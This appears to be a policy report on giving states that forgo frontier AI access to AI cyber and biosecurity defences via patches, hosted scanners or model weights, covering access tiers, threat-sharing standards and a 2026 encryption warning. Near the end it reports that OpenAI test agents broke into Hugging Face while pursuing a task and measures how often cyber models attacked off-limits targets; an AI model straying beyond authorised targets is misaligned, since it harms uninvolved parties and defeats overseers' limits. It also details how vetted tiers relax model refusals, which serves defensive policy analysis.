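# Sharing AI cyber and biosecurity defences with states that forgo frontier AI: outputs, hosted services or models

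## The bargain and the three ways to share

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which are built by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. Several proposed international agreements would have states stop building such models, or build them only up to a limit. A state that accepts would still be at risk from models built elsewhere, which can help people break into its computer networks and may help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Some versions of the bargain would therefore have those who keep frontier AI use it to help defend those who gave it up.

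A restraining state here is one that agrees to forgo or limit frontier AI development, usually in return for something. The provider is either the company that makes the shared AI or the state with legal power over that company, and these two sometimes want different things.

The usual model for such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can supply equipment, materials and know-how agree to share them. The recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies almost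 all of this design to AI. An international AI agency would spread benefits and check compliance, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips. One important difference is that a power reactor does not protect its owner from nuclear attack, whereas defensive AI guards against a danger that comes partly from the provider's own technology.

Defence is only one of the benefits a state might get for its restraint, and rarely the main one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It could attract other countries with "benefits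 such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with economic sanctions held in reserve. Under the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, described in the essay *Sharing the AI Windfall*, coalition members would share benefits to make up for the burdens of regulation.

Few authors ask what defensive AI should go to states that forgo frontier AI. Most of the evidence comes from related cases: access that American companies have given to US allies, older schemes for sharing security information, and nuclear supply. As far as anyone has reported, those allies did not give up any AI programme in return for access.

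### What defensive AI does

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal records or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is the technique or code that takes advantage of the flaw. Software makers remove a flaw by issuing a patch, a change to the program. Until a patch exists, security engineers call the flaw a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to fix it. After the patch is public, the flaw is called an n-day while some machines still lack the patch.

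N-days do a great deal of damage. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026). Microsoft had published a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the software before and after the change to find the flaw, a practice called patch diffing. Where patching is slow, defenders also use detection signatures, patterns that let a monitoring system recognise a known attack.

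AI can now do much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists among AI's uses faster discovery and patching of vulnerabilities, better-tuned defensive systems and stronger threat detection. Some organisations with early access to Claude Mythos, the American company Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used a preview of the model to review eight production systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. The firm says the review would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

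Finding a flaw does not fix it, however. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider programme of help for defenders in October, it conceded that these discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A restraining state with few engineers would find it harder than most to fix the flaws, since somebody has to test each patch and install it on machines that hospitals cannot easily switch off.

AI can help with several biosecurity tasks. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and careful companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making it. AI can help them recognise a hazardous sequence that a customer has altered to evade this comparison. The pattern that identifies such a sequence is also a detection signature. AI can search public health data for early signs of an outbreak. In vaccine and drug design, models predict the shapes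 of proteins and propose candidate molecules, which shortens the search, but the candidates still need laboratory tests and clinical trials. Some of this work protects a state without any transfer, because a DNA company that refuses a dangerous order protects people far outside its own country.

Sharing any of these defences is difficult because defensive skills can also be used to attack. A model that can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and only vetted professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks. How much offensive skill a recipient gains along with the defensive help depends heavily on what the provider hands over.

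### One flaw, three kinds of help

Suppose a provider's AI reads the code of a patient-records program that hospitals in many countries use. It finds that a badly formed laboratory result can make a hospital's server run any commands the sender chooses. Nobody else knows of the flaw, so it is a zero-day.

The provider could choose output sharing, which means handing over what the AI produced, such as patches, signatures or alerts, but no use of the AI itself. Hospitals in the restraining state would receive the patch, and perhaps a signature that lets their network monitors catch an attempted attack before the patch is installed. They would need little beyond staff to install both. But the provider chooses which programs to examine. If it never looked at a billing system that a local firm wrote for the hospitals, that system's flaws would remain. For people who only run the software, Anthropic's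 free scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October 2026, is close to output sharing. The projects receive the findings, and users in any country are safer once they install the resulting patches.

With a hosted service, the recipient uses an AI tool that runs on machines the provider controls. Engineers at the health ministry could scan the records program and then the billing system, and get back a list of flaws with draft patches. However, the ministry's code would pass through the provider's machines. The provider can apply safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters and monitoring) and can close the account. Trusted access is a stricter kind of hosted service that gives vetted defenders capabilities the provider refuses to other users.

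Hosting arrangements differ in who runs the machines. Since November 2026, American public agencies have been able to apply for access to Mythos in a region of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that is suitable for work under American arms-export rules. A restraining state would presumably like an equivalent region run by its own citizens, but a provider would have reasons to hesitate.

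Model transfer goes furthest, because the recipient gets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and runs it on its own computers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The ministry could then scan the billing system without showing its code to anyone, adapt the model to local software, and keep using it if relations with the provider soured. It could also remove the safeguards and search for flaws in a neighbour's hospital software, and the provider could not take the model back. Releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, effectively transfers it to the whole world. A private transfer to one government stays narrower only while that government keeps the weights from leaking.

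### Where this sits in the debate on benefit sharing

The broader literature treats such offers as a form of "benefit sharing", the effort to spread the gains from AI across borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides benefit sharing into three categories: resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns.

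Hosted services clearly count as access. Their scheme also counts downloadable models as access, though a capable set of weights is also a resource from which the recipient can build something new. Output sharing fits less well, because the recipient never uses an AI system. The closest precedent in their report comes from another field. The United States shares space surveillance data and warnings with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions, but it does not share the sensors. Money is not part of any of the three forms. It could pay for engineers to install patches, but it cannot buy access that a provider declines to sell.

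Dennis and colleagues see a security case for sharing, because defensive cyber AI in one country can stop an attack before it spreads to others, so the provider benefits too. They also describe five ways benefit sharing can go wrong, three of which bear directly on this bargain.

A promise to share AI is worth little if AI spreads through ordinary markets anyway. According to one assessment from early 2025, most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. The strongest cyber models of 2026 have been harder to get because their makers held them back, but that may not last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from June 2026, predicted that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have such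 models within a year, if it does not already. An offer of this year's model could therefore lose much of its value before a treaty was ready to sign. A promise to keep sharing the newest model would hold its value better, but would keep the recipient dependent on the provider for longer.

Sharing may also be risky because wider access puts capable systems within reach of more people who would misuse them, and under some forms of access nobody can recall a system once it has spread. Dennis and colleagues raise a concern that more directly threatens the bargain's purpose. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology with a lagging state can tempt it into a race it would otherwise have sat out. This danger is greatest with model transfer, which could give a state that promised restraint a better starting point for breaking that promise.

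The bargain may also be coercive. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or the arrangement could begin fairly and become coercive later, if the provider threatens to withdraw a system that hospitals and ministries have come to rely on. Dennis and colleagues cite the nuclear treaty as a warning, because the restrictions that non-nuclear states accepted for the sake of global security left lasting and increasingly contentious inequalities. They also worry that sharing may prove impractical and may clash with the strategic aims of leading states. Recipients have reason to take both concerns seriously, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

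### Who has the strongest cyber models now

Access so far has followed alliances and the likely scale of damage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. OpenAI soon offered a limited release of its own cyber model to the European Commission and verified defenders. At the start of June, Chatham House described the rest of the world as shut out.

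Anthropic then extended the preview to organisations in 15 more countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that they included Australian companies and the Australian government, and Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, also named Canada and France. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Access has kept widening except for an interruption in June, when, Fortune (2026) reported, the US government barred foreign nationals from a newer version. Since October, vetted security teams have been able to apply for access at three levels.

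In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, even the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria. China's restraint would matter most to the kind of treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Many poorer states lack the engineers, computers or reliable internet connections to use such access if they had it. They might value the help a great deal, but few could have trained a frontier model anyway.

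No agreement yet appears to trade defensive AI for restraint. Business Today reports that organisations must pass security checks to join Anthropic's programme, but does not mention any promises by their governments. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist. In May 2026 the United States and China said they would reopen their official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024.

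### Five tests

Anyone drafting such an agreement would have to choose among patches, hosted scanners and models, or combine them. The choice turns on five tests.

1. Offensive spillover is the help that something shared for defence gives to attackers, including the recipient itself. A patch can reveal the flaw that it closes, while a scanner can find flaws that nobody has closed.
2. Autonomy is what the recipient can do without asking: which systems it examines, how it adapts the tool, and whether it must show its code to a foreign company.
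3. Control of updates covers who decides when a new patch, signature or model version arrives, and whether the recipient can try it out first. A bad update can cause a correlated failure, in which many users fail at once because they depend on the same component.
4. Exposure to cutoff depends on who can stop the help, how fast, and what still works the next day. Installed patches stay in place. A hosted scanner goes dark at once, and a transferred model keeps running but grows old.
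5. Value as an inducement is what the help is worth to a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI, after subtracting whatever it could have obtained anyway.

The strongest conflict is between autonomy and limiting spillover, because a health ministry that can examine any program unobserved can also examine its enemies' programs.

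## The case for sharing only patches, signatures and alerts

A patch fixes a flaw in a hospital's records program without teaching anyone at the hospital how to find another. Attackers can discover the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, a technique called patch diffing, but this reveals only that one flaw, which they can't exploit on machines that have updated. A scanner or a set of model weights could keep supplying them with new flaws. Sharing only outputs therefore carries the least risk of arming the recipient.

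Sharing only these outputs is also cheap to extend to more users. Finding a flaw takes computing power and skilled checking, but a patch costs almost nothing to copy. A provider could therefore promise its outputs to every state that signed an agreement, whereas a hosted scanner uses more computing power with each new user. Some help of this kind already reaches everyone, including Anthropic's free scans of open-source code. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* describes another example, Patch the Planet, which OpenAI helps to fund and the security firm Trail of Bits helped to found. It helps the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software deal with flaws that AI tools have found.

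States with few security engineers gain most from help that arrives ready to use. Britain, for example, is switching to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and about 70% of its internet traffic already has this protection, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. People whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything, the country's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin and other journalists. Patching hospital servers and power stations takes more care, but testing a patch takes far less skill than discovering the flaw it fixes.

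The recipient would also keep every patch and signature it had already installed if the provider withdrew from the agreement. It would lose only future ones, although that loss would grow as attackers found new flaws.

### From discovery to defence

Suppose a provider's AI detects criminals sending malformed laboratory results to hospital servers in one country. To warn hospitals elsewhere, the provider first records clues that defenders could look for, which security engineers call indicators. An indicator might be the internet address the attack comes from, a pattern in the malformed file, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

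The provider then writes the indicators in STIX, a standard format for describing cyber threats. Each indicator contains the pattern to match and its period of validity. Other entries can describe the malicious software, the group behind it and the recommended response. Links between entries show which indicator belongs to which attack. Because every field has a fixed meaning, a machine can read the record without human help.

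TAXII, a companion standard, defines how the records are sent. The provider keeps them in collections on a server, and the recipient's software checks the server at intervals for new ones. That software turns each pattern into a rule for a firewall or network monitor, which then blocks matching traffic or raises an alarm. This can happen within minutes without anyone reading the record, so a mistaken indicator can block legitimate traffic just as quickly.

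Many organisations use a sharing platform instead of a single central server. MISP, a free platform that began in the Belgian military, lets each organisation run its own server and choose which records to synchronise with others. Contributors can mark which details are reliable enough for automatic blocking and which are only context for analysts. A restraining state could run MISP on its own machines, add reports from its own hospitals, and keep its archive if the provider cut the connection.

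Handling labels indicate who may see a record. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main labels. Red restricts information to the people taking part in the exchange. Amber allows recipients to share it with colleagues and their organisation's clients who need it to protect themselves. Green allows sharing within a wider professional community, and clear allows publication. Nothing technical enforces the labels, so the system depends on trust groups, whose members vouch for newcomers and can expel anyone who leaks. MISP adds a technical control by letting the sender choose which organisations or groups of servers receive each record.

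A patch for widely used software has to become public before it can protect most users, so a promise to share patches may add little to what a state would get anyway. An alert about a flaw that nobody has patched is worth much more, but it would normally carry a red or amber label, and each additional government that receives it makes a leak more likely. An agreement that promised "alerts" without specifying which labels the restraining state could receive would let the provider decide whether to share the most valuable ones.

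### The American record

The United States has run a large public programme for sharing cyber threat indicators, called Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. It uses the STIX and TAXII standards and is free to join. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, passes indicators between federal agencies, companies and some foreign partners. None of them joined in exchange for restraint over AI, but the programme shows what happens to a sharing scheme once the technical standards are in place.

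The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of shared indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The number of participants fell from about 300 to 135. Much of the drop in volume occurred because a federal agency that had been a major contributor stopped sending indicators over security concerns about moving data into the system. The inspector general also faulted CISA for having no proper plan to recruit and keep contributors. A later audit found that volume recovered in 2024, but that a small number of contributors supplied most of it.

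Earlier audits found that most indicators came with too little context to act on, even when the numbers were high. A hospital cannot tell from a bare internet address who used it, against whom, or whether an innocent business has since taken it over, so a cautious administrator will hesitate to block it. AI could help, since a model that has analysed an attack can also list the software versions at risk and explain how to test for the problem. But AI would not make the supply less concentrated, since a restraining state would depend on even fewer contributors than the American programme did.

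Companies also hold back information because they fear lawsuits, regulators or the exposure of customers' data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reassure them. It protects companies from liability when they share indicators under its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, and it exempts certain exchanges between competitors from antitrust law. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September of that year. The act protects sharing after that date only if Congress renewed it again. A foreign state that relied on American companies for alerts would be exposed to these lapses and have no say in them.

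CISA has had better results with warnings addressed to particular owners. Under a pilot scheme that began in 2023, its staff scan the internet for devices with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to exploit, then contact whoever runs them. They sent 1,754 notices in 2023, and later scans showed that the owners of 852 of the devices had patched them, otherwise shielded them or taken them offline. Some would surely have done so without the notice, and CISA had no comparison group. Still, a notice that names the machine and the remedy gives its reader an obvious next step, which a long feed of addresses does not. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, similarly sends free daily reports about exposed and infected machines to network owners and to national response teams in more than 170 countries. Targeted notices are probably the better model for a state with few experts.

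### Outputs for biosecurity

Outbreak alerts are the closest biological equivalent. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. A provider's AI could spot unusual clusters of illness in news reports or laboratory data before a government does. The health ministry that receives such an alert can check it by sending doctors to examine patients and test samples.

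DNA companies also need updates to the software that screens their orders. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft and several partners reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that this software failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, which several of them installed. The updated tools caught about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work as toxins. The fix protected people in countries that had no part in the project, but it has no effect at companies that do not screen their orders.

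A provider could also hand over a finished design for a vaccine or drug. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time until American regulators authorised it that December. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, later used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make its own version without Moderna's help. It had laboratory batches by early 2022, long after richer countries had vaccinated most of their adults. Such designs are therefore most useful to states that can already test and produce medicines, or have a firm agreement with someone who can.

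### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key, and digital signatures prove who sent a message or software update. Both usually rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

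The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. American agencies issued a warning on 2 December, three days before the companies made their own announcement. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks as well as spying abroad, told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. A separate statement from three agencies played down any immediate and widespread danger. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid but would not say which algorithms it concerned or whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

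Britain received this briefing as an intelligence partner and did not have to give up any AI programme for it. A state that had forgone frontier AI but was not an intelligence partner would most likely have learned of the danger from a press release. It would have known that some encryption had a problem, but not what the problem was.

Outside experts tried to work out the rest from the wording of the NSA's guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) noted that the list of algorithms to look for included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, but not RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the engineer Hurst (2026) was less confident. The NSA had already preferred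 larger curves and large RSA keys in its 2025 guidance, so the list might look the same with or without a new attack.

*NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Adam Back, who runs the cryptocurrency company Blockstream, called Valsorda's inference a reading mistake. Cornelißen finds some merit in the objection but thinks it doesn't explain why the NSA suddenly accepted a mixed old-and-new method it used to reject, or why eight competing technology companies endorsed its warning. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare pointed to RSA instead, saying he had been briefed but could not give details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to judge the danger while cryptocurrency prices plunged. A health ministry with three engineers would have been unlikely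 to do better than these experts.

The companies could have made the warning easier to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier findings in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, which made publication safer. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result only made an attack somewhat faster and is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

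A provider can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing how. The recipient would create a new pair of keys, hand over the public one, and see whether the provider could work out the secret one. If a full attack were too expensive, they could use a shorter key, and the recipient's experts would have to estimate what the result meant for keys of normal length. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and rival laboratories would know where to look from that alone. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

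Recipients have reasons to want proof. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the NSA once put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. For years cryptographers also suspected some standard elliptic curves that the agency helped create, although Cook considers that suspicion lifted. The NSA has also changed its advice for innocent reasons. The security researcher Steve Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it told those who had not yet moved to save their money for post-quantum algorithms, so a state that promptly followed every instruction would have paid for two migrations.

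Yet a state can often act sensibly on a warning it cannot check if it can check the remedy. The post-quantum standards came out of a years-long public process in which cryptographers everywhere could attack the candidates. Governments had already planned to adopt them because of quantum computers. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about what the NSA knows, but both recommend first protecting traffic that must stay secret for years, since an adversary can record it now and decrypt it later. If the warning turned out to be exaggerated, a state that followed this advice would mainly have done planned work early.

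It is hard to decide how early to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain, which knows at least some of them, kept its existing target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. A ministry that has only the press release cannot tell which timetable to follow. Moving too fast takes engineers away from other work, and Valsorda himself accepts that flaws that let attackers run code remotely may still matter more than cryptography. Delay is also risky, because some devices cannot change algorithms after they leave the factory. Setting a deadline does not ensure that the work gets done. Hurst points out that the US government told its agencies to digitally sign their internet address records by December 2009, and unsigned federal domains still turn up almost seventeen years later.

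The agencies in this case could recommend a tested replacement without naming the weak part, but other alerts would be harder to act on. If the AI found a flaw in the control software of one make of water pump, an alert that withheld the make would be nearly useless, and one that named it without evidence might lead a city to shut down pumps unnecessarily. Output sharing would work better under an agreement that required the provider to include in each serious alert the affected systems, the recommended action, the resources an attack would need and the level of confidence. Where secrecy ruled this out, a few cleared experts from the restraining state could examine the evidence and report only whether they believed it.

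Existing designs for early warning do not give foreign states such a place. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a coordinator inside the US government should collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to defenders, mainly federal agencies and companies, to give them as much time as possible before the news became public. The December disclosure followed a similar route, and it worked for the defenders who were included. A bargain with states that forgo frontier AI would have to add them to the list of recipients or create an international coordinator. Chatham House suggests that middle powers should meanwhile pool their own threat information through the network they already use to discuss AI risks, which includes the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan. They could then compare what each had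 heard and share the few cryptographers able to judge it, though they would still lack the original evidence.

### Whose software gets examined

The main objection to output sharing is that the provider decides what to examine. A company that wants to prevent as much harm as possible will start with operating systems, browsers and popular open-source code, because one patch there protects hundreds of millions of people. That choice is reasonable globally, but it poorly serves a country whose tax office runs on a program a local firm wrote in 2004. No foreign company has a commercial reason to examine that program, and the engineers who wrote it may have retired.

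Attackers do have a reason to attack unusual programs, which become relatively easier targets as popular ones become safer. An attacker with a capable model can also study an obscure tax system as easily as a famous browser. Sharing only outputs could therefore leave a state that forgoes frontier AI well protected against attacks aimed at everyone but badly exposed to one aimed at it, and the targeted attack may be its government's greater worry.

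The provider's government may also have reasons to keep quiet about software flaws. The NSA knew about the flaw behind the WannaCry worm, and had built a tool to exploit it, before outsiders obtained and published the tool. American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. If a provider's AI found a weakness in software that only one foreign government used, that government could not be sure of being told.

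A partial answer is to let recipients submit their own code. The ministry would send the tax program to the provider, whose staff would run the AI on it and return a list of flaws with draft patches. An agreement could guarantee each restraining state a certain amount of analysis every year, let the state choose the programs, and set a deadline for the provider's answers. The model would stay with the provider. The provider could also refuse code that plainly belonged to someone else, which would make it hard for a recipient to use the scheme to look for flaws in the software a neighbour's hospitals use.

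But submitting code requires a good deal of trust. The provider, and perhaps its government, would learn about every flaw before the recipient did, and would have a copy of the program to search for more. A state could ask for the work to be done at a neutral laboratory, or withhold its most sensitive systems, although those may need the help most. Some states could not submit the code at all, because the supplier that owns it will not release it.

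Even complete code does not show how a ministry has set up its network, and many break-ins exploit a careless setting or a stolen password rather than a programming error. Finding those weaknesses means examining the running system and using each result to decide what to check next. That is slow if the state has to send files to a foreign laboratory and wait for a list of weaknesses, so a state that needs this kind of help will soon want to use the tool itself.

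## The case for hosted services open to vetted defenders

In 2026 CERT Polska, which responds to cyberattacks on Polish networks, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026).

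A feed of finished patches would have helped only if OpenAI had examined RouterOS. With a hosted service, the Polish team could start from attacks it knew about and base each new question on the previous answer.

OpenAI gave up little control. The model weights stayed on machines run by OpenAI or its cloud partners, its safeguards still applied, and it could have closed the account at any time. The recipient needs good engineers but avoids the large expense of a data centre full of AI chips. When the provider releases a better model, the recipient can switch to it without installing anything, provided its level of access covers the new model.

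### From application to revocation

A request to break into a hospital's server can be worded the same way by the hospital's own tester and by a criminal. A filter that checks only the wording has to refuse both or help both. Trusted access also takes into account who is asking and what that person has permission to test.

In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) describe three approaches to "differential access", each stricter than the last. AI developers would choose between them according to how dangerous a capability is. Under "promote access", the developer encourages wide use. Under "manage access", what users can do depends on who they are and why they need access. Under "deny by default", the developer refuses everyone except a few closely vetted defenders. They argue that defenders should get priority even under this strictest approach, because adversaries will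 eventually have similar capabilities and defenders need time to prepare. The leading companies now use something like all three at once, with ordinary code review open to anyone and the most dangerous work reserved for a few organisations.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the steps in unusual detail. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It then applies for one of three tiers:

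- Defense Access covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software and the checking of suspected flaws. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attempts to break into systems, for up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access allows high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

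In-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The listed requirements do not include separate confirmation from the systems' owners. The requirements also cover account security, because anyone who stole a vetted user's login would gain that user's permissions. Higher tiers require phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls and background checks on staff.

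Approved users still face some filters. Every tier prohibits the mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference, among other things. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what users do, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the company's three levels of access in May 2026, using a publicly known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit, but could offer a tool to find vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, the level meant for most vetted defenders, built a vulnerable test server and a working exploit for it, but declined to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited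 preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote a tool to attack the live site and successfully tried it on the test server.

The published request to GPT-5.5-Cyber named a website but included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. At that level of access, the protection came mostly from vetting users and monitoring their accounts. OpenAI said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5.

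In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests, while the general model it was built on completed 1.5% with standard access and 2% with Blue access. A ministry with Blue access would therefore get help investigating a break-in but very little help simulating a sophisticated one.

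GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is more capable than GPT-5.6-Cyber and more tightly controlled. OpenAI rates it Critical, the highest category on its cyber risk scale and one step above GPT-5.6-Cyber (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). OpenAI also trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. After agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task in July, the company built a test that gives the model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easy targets it must leave alone. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these targets in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

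That improvement matters to governments because an agent that strayed from a ministry's network into one in a neighbouring country could cause a diplomatic incident. But OpenAI designed the test around one kind of failure, and zero failures in testing do not rule out rare mistakes on real networks.

OpenAI tightened the rules around the model as well. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) lists stricter identity and account checks, more monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests something high-risk. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. Even organisations with Red access need a separate approval at first.

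How much a defender can do with "the best current model" therefore depends on its access tier. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue customers can use the newer general model GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards, and need Red access to reduce its refusals. An agreement that promised "access" to a state forgoing frontier AI, but didn't name the tier, could give that state much less than it expected.

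### Which governments have access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of widely used software, grew from about 50 partners in April 2026 to about 200 in June. Anthropic reported that by June the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, many of which still needed checking and patching. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. It also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best home for such work.

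Until such a body exists, the companies decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months before the June expansion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those given access. In October Anthropic moved existing members into the Specialized Access tier, where it reviews new applicants jointly with the US government.

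Zorz reports that since the limited release in the spring, ENISA has used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, all of which have been fixed. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. That is a good rate for automated findings, which have often overwhelmed volunteer maintainers with false alarms.

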